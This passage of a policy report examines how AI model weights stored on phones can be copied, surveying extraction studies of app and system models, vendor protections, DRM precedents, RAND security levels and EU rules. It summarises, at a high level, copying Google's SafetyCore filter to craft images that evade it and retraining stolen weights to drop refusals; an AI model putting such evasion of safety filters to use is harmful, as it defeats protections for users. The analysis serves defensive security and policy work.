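Tapping the memory connections in a phone would take more skill than the server attacks did, because the memory chips have no slots for an interposer and manufacturers often stack them directly on the processor. None of the teams tried it. An attack that also needed control of the operating system would have to get past any check a server makes for unlocked phones.

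But an attacker who did reach the connections on a phone with unencrypted working memory could copy the weights without a dictionary or a key. Stacked memory makes access harder, but it is not a substitute for encryption.

The server results suggest that the value of memory encryption in future phones will depend on how the encryption is done. Deterministic encryption would hide a model's weights from a casual observer but could still expose the smaller secrets that give access to them.

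### What side-channel protection costs on an accelerator

Protecting the weights inside the accelerator is harder than encrypting them in memory, because the chip has to use them in its calculations. Kurian and colleagues explain that most published defences are unsuitable for existing products. Masking requires specially designed circuits, and shuffling the order of the calculations works on chips that do them one at a time but not on accelerators that do many at once.

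They therefore developed a defence for an unmodified Google Edge TPU, a small commercial AI accelerator. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same function, and the device picks one version of each layer at random every time it runs the model. Two versions of each of 28 layers, for example, would give 2^28 combinations, or about 268 million. An attacker who averages many measurements would therefore mix different sets of weights.

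The team tested the defence with a standard statistical check for leakage, in which a score above 4.5 means the signals depend detectably on the data. In the strongest configuration, scores fell below 4.5 for most of one network, and that network's accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent. Model size and running time grew in proportion to the number of versions, because the chip calculates every version and keeps only the chosen one's result.

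This would take a lot of memory and bandwidth for a language model. Two versions of every layer would double the example model from 1.5 GB to 3 GB, and the phone would have to read 60 GB a second to generate 20 tokens a second. The check is also limited evidence that the defence works, because it tests for one type of leakage, some layers still scored above the threshold, and a low score does not prove that a determined attacker would fail. The defence also would not help if someone read the weights from memory, since any one version of each layer is enough for a working model.

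Estimates for other kinds of hardware differ widely. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) cite a survey that found masking computationally infeasible on microcontrollers, but they expect devices with more computing power, such as phones, to support stronger defences. In a conference talk, *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) warns that a chip can leak a model's weights even when it computes on encrypted data, and argues that the right cryptographic methods can stop such attacks with an overhead that is high but manageable at scale. The talk gives no figures for this overhead. None of these studies measured a protected accelerator running a language model of the size that phones now use.

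## What has happened to models and other shared secrets on consumer devices

Researchers who copy models from phones rarely need to measure emissions or induce faults. Many developers store their models in files that a phone's owner can read. Others encrypt the files but leave the decrypted weights in ordinary memory while the app runs.

### Surveys of models inside apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, and 602 of these (41 per cent) did not encrypt their models.

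The team then tried to copy the encrypted models from a sample of 82 apps, using widely available analysis tools on their own phones. Many apps required a local bank account or phone number to run their models, so the researchers got the machine-learning functions working in only 29. They recovered models from 18 of those, or 62 per cent, though the paper gives the success rate as 66 per cent.

That percentage is a poor estimate for all apps that encrypt their models, because the sample was small and the researchers chose it partly for the models' popularity. But they deliberately used simple tools and allowed only two hours per app, so a more determined attacker would probably have done better.

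App developers often buy face recognition or card scanning from a specialist supplier, and many of the supplier's customers receive the same model. Sun and colleagues calculated that the models they had copied affected 347 apps. They present no case of a competitor selling a product built on a stolen model. The closest evidence of misuse is 60 cases in which several apps shared one software licence, including one case involving 12 apps.

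The researchers contacted 12 companies and received five replies. One company had not known its models could leak, and another had not understood the consequences. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for suitable hardware. The fifth had encrypted its models and began work on stronger protection.

Encryption was even rarer in a more recent count. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The team recovered about 90 per cent of the encrypted models, compared with a third when it used the 2020 study's method.

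These figures do not show that protection has become rarer. The 2020 study counted apps and included Chinese stores, where encryption was more common, while the later one counted models in a single format. The later study also searched for recognisable file names, so it may have missed encrypted models with other names.

Some developers compile a model into machine code instead of encrypting it, which makes the weights harder to recognise. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover 96 compiled models. They recovered nearly identical versions of the 88 that used full-precision numbers. For the eight that used lower-precision numbers, they produced working approximations with an average accuracy of 72 per cent.

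### Models that come with the operating system

Apple and Google have more control over a phone than an app developer does, so they could protect their own models better. Yet researchers have copied many of these models too.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) took 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368. They did not recognise encryption in any of the file formats they examined. The models do small jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. The study does not cover Apple's language model.

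The count includes copies of the same model from different devices and some files from systems several years old. The researchers classified files from short samples, and a stricter test would have accepted 238 blocks of raw weights instead of 281. The remaining files were not necessarily protected, since many used formats that the automatic test could not classify.

Apple protects these models against alteration by storing them on a part of the system storage that the device checks for changes when it starts. This check stops an attacker from permanently replacing a model on a normal phone, but it doesn't keep the model secret. Agyemang and colleagues reported three other problems to Apple, which replied that none crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report that the weights were readable, so the reply doesn't show whether Apple considers them secret.

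A leaked model can cause harm even if nobody wants to build a product from it. SafetyCore, a service that Google introduced on Android in November 2024, checks images for nudity on the phone rather than on a server. Google Messages uses the result to blur images and warn the user. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model from a Pixel 6, where it was unencrypted, and used the copy to find small changes to images that made the filter misclassify them.

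The researchers work for Skyld AI, a security company, and tested one version of the service on one phone. Their result still illustrates a second risk of sharing a model across phones. Every phone with that version has the same weights, so an image that fools one copy should fool the others. Encryption would have made the filter harder to study, but it would not have fixed the underlying weakness, which is that someone who has the weights can fool the filter.

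### What Google, Apple and Samsung state about protection

**Google.** Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, also runs in the Chrome browser on desktop computers. In May 2026, after users noticed a large unexplained file, Google confirmed that the file was the model. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), the file takes up several gigabytes and Chrome downloads it by default. In its statement, Google described the model's uses and explained how to remove it, but did not mention keeping the weights secret.

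Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) also does not mention encryption. According to the page, Chrome chooses a version of the model, for example one with 2 or 4 billion weights, based on the computer's speed. Chrome runs on computers from many manufacturers, so Google could not rely on one kind of secure chip to protect the file. Hiding this model from computer owners is probably not a high priority for Google, though the company has not said so.

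Google's *Gemini Nano* states that AICore, a system component on Android phones, manages the Gemini Nano model's weights "to provide a secure environment for on-device AI". Google also states that most apps cannot connect to AICore and that AICore has no direct internet access. It presents these restrictions as protection for users' data. They may also make it harder for a malicious app to reach the weights, but they are not evidence that the weights are protected from the phone's owner.

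Google would lose less from a leak of its next phone model, because much of that model may already be public. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, call Gemma 4 the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano, and Google (2026) offers Gemma 4 under an open licence. A thief who copied the new Gemini Nano would gain only what Google had added to the public version.

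**Apple.** Developers can choose to encrypt the models in their iPhone apps when they build them, according to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*. The phone fetches the key when it first loads the model and then stores the key securely, according to an answer on Apple's developer forum, *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*. The security consultancy Securing reports in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* that FairPlay, the system Apple uses to protect paid media, handles the key and the decryption. Securing found the key hard to extract. None of these sources claims that the weights stay encrypted while the model runs.

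Apple took a different approach with the language model in its 2025 operating systems, giving developers a version they could run on a Mac or Linux machine. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* offered this version as part of a toolkit for training small additions to the model. The toolkit was available to members of Apple's developer programme who accepted its terms and conditions.

For that generation, then, Apple relied at least partly on a contract to control how developers used the weights. The toolkit does not work with the 2026 systems, and a reply on Apple's forum, in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, confirms without explanation that Apple has stopped supporting such additions. Apple may have wanted to keep the new model more private, or it may have found the additions too much trouble to maintain.

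**Samsung.** Of the three companies, Samsung offered the service closest to form B, in which secure hardware guards the key to an encrypted model. Samsung (2022) promoted it by calling an app's model "the secret sauce" that was "just sitting there on the device". Samsung's *Securing ML models* and *Encrypt and execute model* describe how it worked:

1. The developer encrypted the model and listed the apps that could use it.
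2. The phone proved to Samsung's server that it was running genuine software.
3. The server sent a key from an HSM to a program in the phone's TEE, wrapped so that only that phone could open it.
4. The TEE program used this key to obtain the model's own key, which it gave to a system service.
5. The service decrypted the model and passed it to the graphics processor or another accelerator.

The service therefore protected the weights in storage and from other apps, but it did not keep them inside the TEE while the model ran. Samsung warned that a model's data could remain in a graphics processor's memory for some time after the app finished with it.

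The design also appears to have relied on a shared key, though Samsung does not say so outright in its description. Samsung gave developers a tool that encrypted models with one public key, and the resulting file could go to any supported phone. Those phones must therefore have held the same private key, even though the server wrapped it differently for each one.

Samsung introduced Knox ML Model Protection in 2021 and discontinued it with Android 15, according to its *End of support Knox ML Model Protection*, which gives no reason. Low demand, maintenance costs and a change of strategy are all possible explanations. Academic interest in the problem has been considerable. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property.

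### Why a shared secret needs more protection

Phone makers accept some risk that a well-equipped attacker will break into an individual phone. Weights need a higher standard of protection because, unlike a phone's keys, they are the same on every phone and the developer cannot recall them. A thief needs to break into only one phone, can choose the easiest one to attack, and can then copy the weights at almost no cost.

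A phone's resistance therefore has to be judged against the value of the whole model, not that value divided by the number of phones, even if the model contributes only a few dollars to the price of each phone.

Suppose developing an attack costs $200,000 and carrying it out on one phone costs another $5,000. The phone contains a payment key worth $2,000 to a thief and a model worth $5 million.

| | Payment key | Model weights |
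|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing the attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of attacking one phone | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Gain from the first phone | $2,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Result after one phone | Loss of $203,000 | Profit of $4,795,000 |
| Result after 100 phones | Loss of $500,000 | No need to attack more than one |

The same hardware is strong enough to protect payment keys but far too weak to protect model weights. A thief who wants payment keys would always lose money, because each additional phone costs more to attack than its key is worth. An attack on the weights would be worth trying even with a 5 per cent chance of success, because the expected gain of $250,000 exceeds the total cost of $205,000.

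The result depends heavily on the $5 million figure. Wang and colleagues note that developing a language model for phones may cost millions of dollars. For a smaller model, Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save $772,040 on a year's work by five engineers, plus data and computing. They acknowledge that this kind of estimate is subjective.

Development cost is also an imperfect measure of a thief's gain. If a free model is nearly as good, a competitor has little reason to pay for a stolen one. A company that used stolen weights openly would also risk a lawsuit, which makes the weights worth less to it. A government that wanted the model for its own use might not be deterred by either. The developer's loss can be larger than any one thief's gain, because several competitors can use the same copy.

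### Can developers avoid the problem?

Encrypting the model differently for each phone stops one phone's encrypted file from working on another. But the attacker in the example would still need only one phone, because every file decrypts to the same weights.

**Frequent updates** make a stolen model outdated, but it still works. Google regularly releases new versions of Gemini Nano and says that each update replaces the whole model. If an attack exploits the phone's hardware, a thief can reuse it on each new version. In the example, the second model would cost only $5,000 to extract, so updates could even make the original $200,000 a better investment. Updates help if they also fix the flaw that made the attack possible and the new model will not run on phones without the fix.

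Hidden **watermarks** let a developer recognise its own model. *THEMIS* added them to models in existing apps. A marked model gives a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a particular small pattern, so the developer can test a suspicious app by sending it such images. The method worked in 327 of the 403 apps, about 81 per cent. In laboratory tests it sometimes made the models noticeably less accurate, by up to about 13 percentage points when suitable data was unavailable.

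Huang, Zhang and colleagues present watermarking as a way to prove ownership, not to prevent theft. It could deter a company from selling a product that uses a stolen model, because the original developer could test the product for the watermark and sue. It would not help against someone who uses the model privately. A developer could also put a slightly different watermark in each phone's copy of the model to trace the source of a leak, though a thief with several phones could compare the weights and look for differences.

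**A short useful life** is the strongest of these replies because it reduces the value of what the thief steals. If the $5 million model loses half its value every six months, it is worth $312,500 after two years. An attack that takes two years to develop, as EUCLEAK did, would then barely cover the costs in the example. However, the delay protects only the first model, because once the attack exists, the thief can extract the next one while it is new.

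Developers can also choose which models to put on phones. A company that releases only models that are close in quality to free alternatives, or that it expects to replace soon, may not need hardware that can resist an expensive attack. This approach would not suit a company whose phone model is far better than anything its competitors can get.

### How phones protect paid video

Film studios have faced a similar problem for decades. They send the same film to millions of people, and one good copy is enough to supply everyone who wants it without paying. Their response is the closest thing on today's phones to form C, the protected path from storage to accelerator.

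Widevine, Google's system for protecting video, is a common example. At its highest level, L1, the streaming service encrypts the video and sends the key to the phone's TEE. The TEE has the video decrypted into memory that Android cannot read. A video decoder built into the main chip turns that data into the picture, and a protected connection carries it to the screen. Dedicated circuits handle the demanding processing, so the video plays at full speed without passing through a small security chip.

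Playing protected video involves much less data than running a language model. A 4K film typically streams at around 25 megabits (about 3 MB) a second, while the 3-billion-weight example model needs 30 GB a second, about 10,000 times as much. Decoded video is a fairer comparison because the protected memory has to hold it. At 24 frames a second and 1.5 bytes per pixel, decoded 4K video comes to about 0.3 GB a second, a hundredth of what the model needs.

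Studios also want evidence that the protection works. MovieLabs, a technology company jointly owned by the major Hollywood studios, published a specification for 4K films in 2013. It calls for hardware-based security, a protected path for the video and independent certification. The specification differs from a public certification scheme such as Common Criteria because each studio decides which of the requirements to put in its contracts. AI developers could impose similar conditions on phone makers, but a company that makes both the phone and the model would be setting conditions for itself.

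Streaming services also vary picture quality according to the security of the device. They commonly restrict devices using Widevine's lowest level, L3, which relies on software alone, to lower quality. In 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3's protection. The damage was limited where services had reserved their best versions for devices with L1, the highest level. An AI company could likewise send its best model only to phones with stronger protection and a smaller one to the rest, so that an attacker could not get the best model from a weakly protected phone.

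### How long earlier protections lasted

Video systems and game consoles have both failed in ways that are relevant to model weights. Like phones with AI models, they contain a valuable secret, and their owners have time and physical access.

| System | Introduced | What went wrong | Time until the failure became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP, which encrypts video on its way to a screen | 2000 | The master secret behind every device's keys leaked | About 10 years |
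| AACS, for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | 2006 | Hackers recovered keys from player software on PCs | Less than a year |
| Original Xbox | 2001 | A researcher read a key shared by all the consoles from a connection between two chips | About 6 months |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | Researchers found a flaw in start-up code built into the main chip | About 13 months |

HDCP shows the risk of relying on a different key for each device. Each device had its own keys, but the licensing body derived them all from one master secret. In 2001, Scott Crosby and colleagues showed that someone with the keys from about 40 devices could calculate that secret. The master secret appeared on the internet in 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine.

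AACS shows the limits of replacing keys. Its designers expected some players to be compromised and gave the licensing body a way to stop those players from playing future discs. The body used it in 2007 after hackers recovered keys from player software. According to press reports, hackers had the replacement keys about a week before the first discs that needed them went on sale. Even if the new keys had stayed secret, they could not have protected films already copied.

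The Xbox attack is the closest to an attack on a phone's working memory. Andrew Huang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 2002. Microsoft had hidden a key inside one chip, but the console sent the key over a fast connection to another chip at startup, and Huang intercepted it there. Microsoft had apparently assumed the connection was too fast for a hobbyist to monitor. Phone memory is faster still and harder to reach, but the case is a reason to doubt that speed alone will protect unencrypted weights.

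Nintendo corrected the flaw in later Switch consoles but could not repair the ones it had already sold, because the start-up code was built into the chip. The weakness that the Donjon attacked in MediaTek's phone chip also cannot be repaired on phones already sold, although that attack used a physical fault instead of a programming error.

These are well-known failures, so they do not show how long a typical system lasts. Microsoft's Xbox One did far better. For more than ten years after its release in 2013, nobody published an attack that gave full control of the console. Microsoft put the keys in a security processor inside the main chip. It also let owners run their own software in an official developer mode, which removed one common reason for attacking a console.

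The Xbox One is encouraging evidence that a consumer device can withstand attacks by its owners for a long time. But a console maker has a second defence that an AI developer lacks. Even if someone copies a game, an unmodified console won't run the copy without a valid signature, so each player who wants to use it has to modify a console, whereas stolen weights will run on any computer with enough memory.

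Films are a closer match in this respect, since a copied film plays on any screen. Studios cannot prevent every copy, because a viewer can point a camera at the screen. A model's weights never have to leave the device, although someone can use the model's answers to train an imitation. Studios can survive a good deal of copying because many viewers still pay, but an AI developer's loss may come from a single competitor or government copying the model, and payments from millions of honest customers would not make up for it.

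## What security rules ask of model weights and whether they reach phones

Most published guidance on protecting model weights assumes the developer controls the building where the weights are stored. Once a model is on a phone, the phone's owner controls its surroundings, so many of the recommended measures stop working. The EU designed its rules for digital identity wallets with phones in mind, so they are a better guide to what strict protection on a phone would involve.

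### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Where the developer keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in cloud providers' data centres, encrypted |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Only on servers in guarded data centres, not on local devices such as laptops |
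| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | In a few centrally managed places, behind at least two locked doors or checkpoints |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | On isolated equipment, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | On a completely isolated network, or in HSMs built for machine learning |

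A model stored on customers' phones fails RAND's second security level because of its location, no matter how good the phone's secure element is. A company that ships such a model breaks no rule, because RAND wrote the levels as a rough guide for the most capable models of the time.

Some of RAND's measures also depend on the models being large. For SL3, RAND suggests limiting a server that holds the weights to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a 1-terabyte model but only 156 days for the 1.5-gigabyte example model. RAND acknowledges that such limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

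For SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing, which means running the model in a TEE that can prove what software it contains. RAND says this TEE must resist physical attacks, and noted in 2024 that the versions for graphics processors did not. The machine-learning HSM proposed for SL5 would hold the weights as well as their keys, and its hardware would allow only inference and restricted fine-tuning. RAND knew of no existing product of this kind, but expects companies to use such devices even for models installed on a customer's premises. That is the closest its study comes to discussing a device in a user's hands. RAND also calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, apparently an error, because that standard has only four levels.

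*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level into a draft standard. It would keep weights in "enclaves" with no connection to outside networks, each inside a single building. Every AI accelerator there would have its own secure element for keys. The draft also requires tamper protection wherever sensitive data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's memory and computing cores. Form B fails that requirement because it protects the key but leaves the weights readable. Thiergart and colleagues report that makers of commercial accelerators still exclude physical attacks from their threat models. They advise AI companies to approach chip makers early because new hardware protections take years to develop.

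In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND extended its earlier framework to the techniques behind AI models. RAND says this know-how is spread across documents and people's heads, while weights "can be centralized and secured". A developer gives up this advantage by putting a copy of the weights on every phone.

### The EU's code of practice

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's security measures are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

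The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × weights × training tokens. By this rule, a model with 3 billion weights would reach the threshold only after training on about 560 trillion tokens, many times more than developers have reported using. Most models that run on phones are therefore probably below the threshold, although that could change if regulators also counted the training of a larger model from which the small one was derived.

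The chapter's measures for "unreleased" parameters show what would happen if a company tried to follow them for a private model on phones:

| Measure | Effect on customers' phones |
|---|---|
| Keep a registry of every device that stores the parameters | Feasible, but the list could include millions of devices that the developer does not manage |
| Raise an alert if someone copies the parameters to an unmanaged device | An owner can make the copy offline, where no alert reaches the developer |
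| Encrypt stored parameters and keep the keys on a TPM | Feasible on phones with similar hardware; this is form B |
| Decrypt parameters only into temporary memory and for legitimate use | Feasible, but the owner may be able to read that memory |
| Use attested TEEs while the model runs, as appropriate | Possible in prototypes, which exclude physical attacks |
| Restrict physical access to data centres | No equivalent, because the owner holds the phone |

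A company may replace a listed measure if it can justify how the alternative achieves the same objective. Justifying an alternative to controls on physical access would be difficult, because the attacker has bought the device. The code also requires companies to report a serious breach involving the theft of weights within five days of learning about it, but a developer might never learn that somebody had copied a model from a phone.

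### Confidential inference on other people's machines

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes the design closest to a phone's situation, although it does not discuss phones. The design assumes that the model's owner, the user who supplies the questions and the provider whose hardware runs the model do not trust one another. With this design, a developer could install a model at a cloud company, at a smaller site near its users or on a customer's premises without revealing the weights.

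The most protective arrangement it describes lets only the accelerator decrypt the weights. The main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read, so taking control of the operating system is not enough to copy the model. A weaker arrangement attaches an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE and sends the weights between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this version "is not airtight". Form C on a phone would need something like the stronger arrangement, with physical protection added.

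In either version, the hardware's owner is a possible attacker, as on a phone. But the design relies on the service provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the keys the hardware uses to prove its identity. A cloud company can guarantee this for machines in its own buildings, but a phone maker would have to guarantee it for phones that strangers have opened. The paper lists physical attacks among the flaws that may affect the underlying hardware. Its main advice on such flaws is to watch for new disclosures and install patches promptly, but a phone's owner who wants the weights would avoid installing the patches.

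The paper also describes attackers who bring back an old, flawed version of the protected software because the key server still accepts it. The defense is to withdraw that version's access to the key, but this may be too late for a phone that works offline, since it may already have the key. A thief can also store an encrypted copy of the weights until somebody finds a way to decrypt it. Every buyer of the phone would have such a copy, although the model may be worth little by then.

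### The identity wallet as a model for regulation

The component that holds the secret keys of the EU's digital identity wallet must be tamper-resistant and certified. Oberhansl and colleagues report that a draft of the implementing rules names EAL4+ and AVA_VAN.5 as possible certification targets. A Pixel with a Titan M2 chip might qualify. Phones without suitable hardware are to use a remote HSM.

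If regulators applied the same rule to a private model, the component that holds and uses the weights would have to be certified to resist expert physical attack. A phone without such a component would have to leave the weights on a server. No certified secure element can hold and run a language model of the size that phones now use, so the rule would move all such models to servers, even for the most expensive phones.

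The remote option would require far more computation for models than for identities. A wallet's HSM produces a short signature to prove someone's identity, whereas a model's server would have to perform billions of multiplications for every token. Users would also need a network connection, and their questions would leave the phone. Confidential inference could hide the questions from the server's operator, but the phone would still need a connection.

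In another respect, the remote option suits models better than wallets, because the poorly protected login key on the phone is less useful to a thief. A thief with a wallet's login key may be able to impersonate a citizen, while one with a remote model's key can query the model until the developer cancels the key but cannot download the weights.

Regulators also have a stronger reason to impose strict hardware rules on wallets than on model weights. A forged identity can harm a person who had no say in how the wallet was built. Copying a model that suggests replies to messages mostly harms the company that chose to ship it, and that company can decide how much protection is worth buying. The argument for compulsory protection would be stronger for a model that could endanger the public if stolen.

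### Secure elements under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software or digital hardware, and it has a category for smartcards and secure elements. CEN, one of the European standards bodies writing the detailed requirements, circulated a draft of *Cybersecurity requirements for smartcards or similar devices, including secure elements* in January 2026 and plans to publish it in September 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that products built to it meet the Act's corresponding requirements.

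The draft covers the applications that run on a secure element, while a companion standard covers the chip and platform beneath them. Depending on the risk, an application would need an evaluation at AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. Such evaluations could narrow one of the scope gaps in form B. For example, Titan M2's chip certificate excludes the software that decides whether to approve a request, and the security of a model's file key depends on that decision.

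The draft does not extend to the rest of the phone. It excludes applications that run on other kinds of platform, so it would not cover a language model on an NPU. The uses it describes include identity documents, bank cards and SIMs, whose secrets are small enough to stay inside the chip. A phone maker could comply fully with the standard for its secure element while leaving the model weights unencrypted in working memory.

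### What keeping the weights secret would achieve

Governments may want to keep model weights secret to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and companies may want to do so to protect their investment. The governments' reason is weak for the models now on phones, which are usually much less capable than their developers' best. The best downloadable models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who wants a general-purpose model can probably download a better one than the phone contains.

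Protecting the weights also does not stop someone from imitating the model through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. RAND's defences against this rely on a server that limits the number of questions and blocks suspicious patterns. If the model runs offline on a phone, the model's developer sees none of the questions. At 20 tokens a second, one phone could produce 1.7 million tokens of answers a day, and 100 phones could produce about 5 billion in a month if they ran continuously without slowing down. RAND points out that even its proposed machine-learning HSM would not prevent the misuse of permitted queries, and the same would be true of forms A and C.

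Imitation is still a poor substitute for theft in some cases. The imitator has to pay for training, and the new model may perform worse on tasks that its training questions did not cover. Stolen weights work immediately and include everything the developer added. This matters most to companies whose models depend on data that others cannot obtain, such as a fraud detector trained on a bank's own records, because a specialised model may have no free substitute, while a general chatbot has many.

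Someone who steals a model's weights can also retrain it to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. RAND considers unrestricted misuse "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights. For a general phone model, the additional danger is small if an equally capable model is available to download, because the attacker could alter that one instead. A filter's weights, however, help an attacker fool every phone that uses the same filter, as the researchers who copied Google's SafetyCore model demonstrated.

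The models on phones are also growing. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion weights, and a startup has reportedly fitted one with 27 billion onto an iPhone. Companies may also stop publishing such strong models, so downloadable models might not stay close to the best closed ones. If that happened while phone models kept improving, a phone's model could have abilities that no downloadable model had. Keeping its weights secret would then matter much more than it does now, and the phone would depend on hardware designed today to do that.

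### Four policy options

**Certifying only the key store** is the easiest option because the chips, laboratories and standards already exist. Someone who copied the model file from storage could not use it without the key. This option also fits the code of practice, which calls for keys on a TPM. But an owner who reads the weights from working memory does not need to attack the certified chip. A phone maker might still advertise the model as protected by certified hardware, and buyers could easily think the certificate covers the weights. Regulators would need to require an accurate description of what it covers. They would also have to decide what to do about the large majority of Android phones, on which apps cannot use StrongBox.

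**A protection profile for model weights** would address the scope gap directly. An industry group could write one for form C by extending the existing profile for secure subsystems inside a larger chip. Developers could then compare phones, and chip makers would know what to build.

The main objection is that no current phone is likely to pass. Phone makers would also have to repeat much of the work whenever they redesigned the NPU, and a laboratory with only a few months to examine such a large system could miss serious flaws. Makers could sooner meet a profile with separate levels for software and physical attacks, since the TrustZone and pKVM prototypes already aim at the lower, software level. But makers might stop at that level, and customers might not notice the difference. Because phones would share the same secret weights, the pass mark would also need to be stricter than for keys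 that differ from phone to phone.

Independent physical testing could begin before anyone agrees on a profile. A developer would give a laboratory an ordinary phone loaded with a decoy model, so that a successful attack would leak nothing valuable, and ask the laboratory to recover the weights by any route. RAND's study and the code of practice already include related exercises. At RAND's SL4, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get them out. The code calls for testers to try frequently to break a company's defences.

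Such a test would supply evidence that the published prototypes lack. But it would be limited to one phone, one team and the attacks known at the time, so a failed attempt would be weak evidence that the phone is secure. If the developer pays the laboratory and can keep the result private, both have reasons to prefer an easy test. A regulator could choose the laboratory and require a public statement of how long it worked, which parts it attacked and whether it succeeded. The statement could leave out instructions that would help a thief.

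**Limiting what companies ship** is the only one of the four that works against every attacker who holds a phone. It needs no new hardware and, like the wallet's remote HSM, keeps the secret off the phone. A company could run routine tasks on the phone with a model whose theft it could tolerate, and keep the sensitive model on a server. Tasks that move to the server would lose offline use, local privacy and quick responses, and the company would have to defend the server and pay for its computing.

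This option requires a way to decide which models are too sensitive to ship, and regulators could adapt a test from the code of practice. Under the code, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. For phones, the reference could be the best downloadable model. A private model that scored no higher would add little danger if stolen, and its owner could decide how much to spend on protecting it. A model that scored clearly higher on dangerous abilities would stay on a server until downloadable models matched it or a phone passed a suitable physical test.

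Benchmarks are an imperfect measure, and this test would not measure the commercial value of a specialised model, so the developer would have to judge that itself. Phone makers would also dislike the test, because it could hold back the models they most want to advertise.
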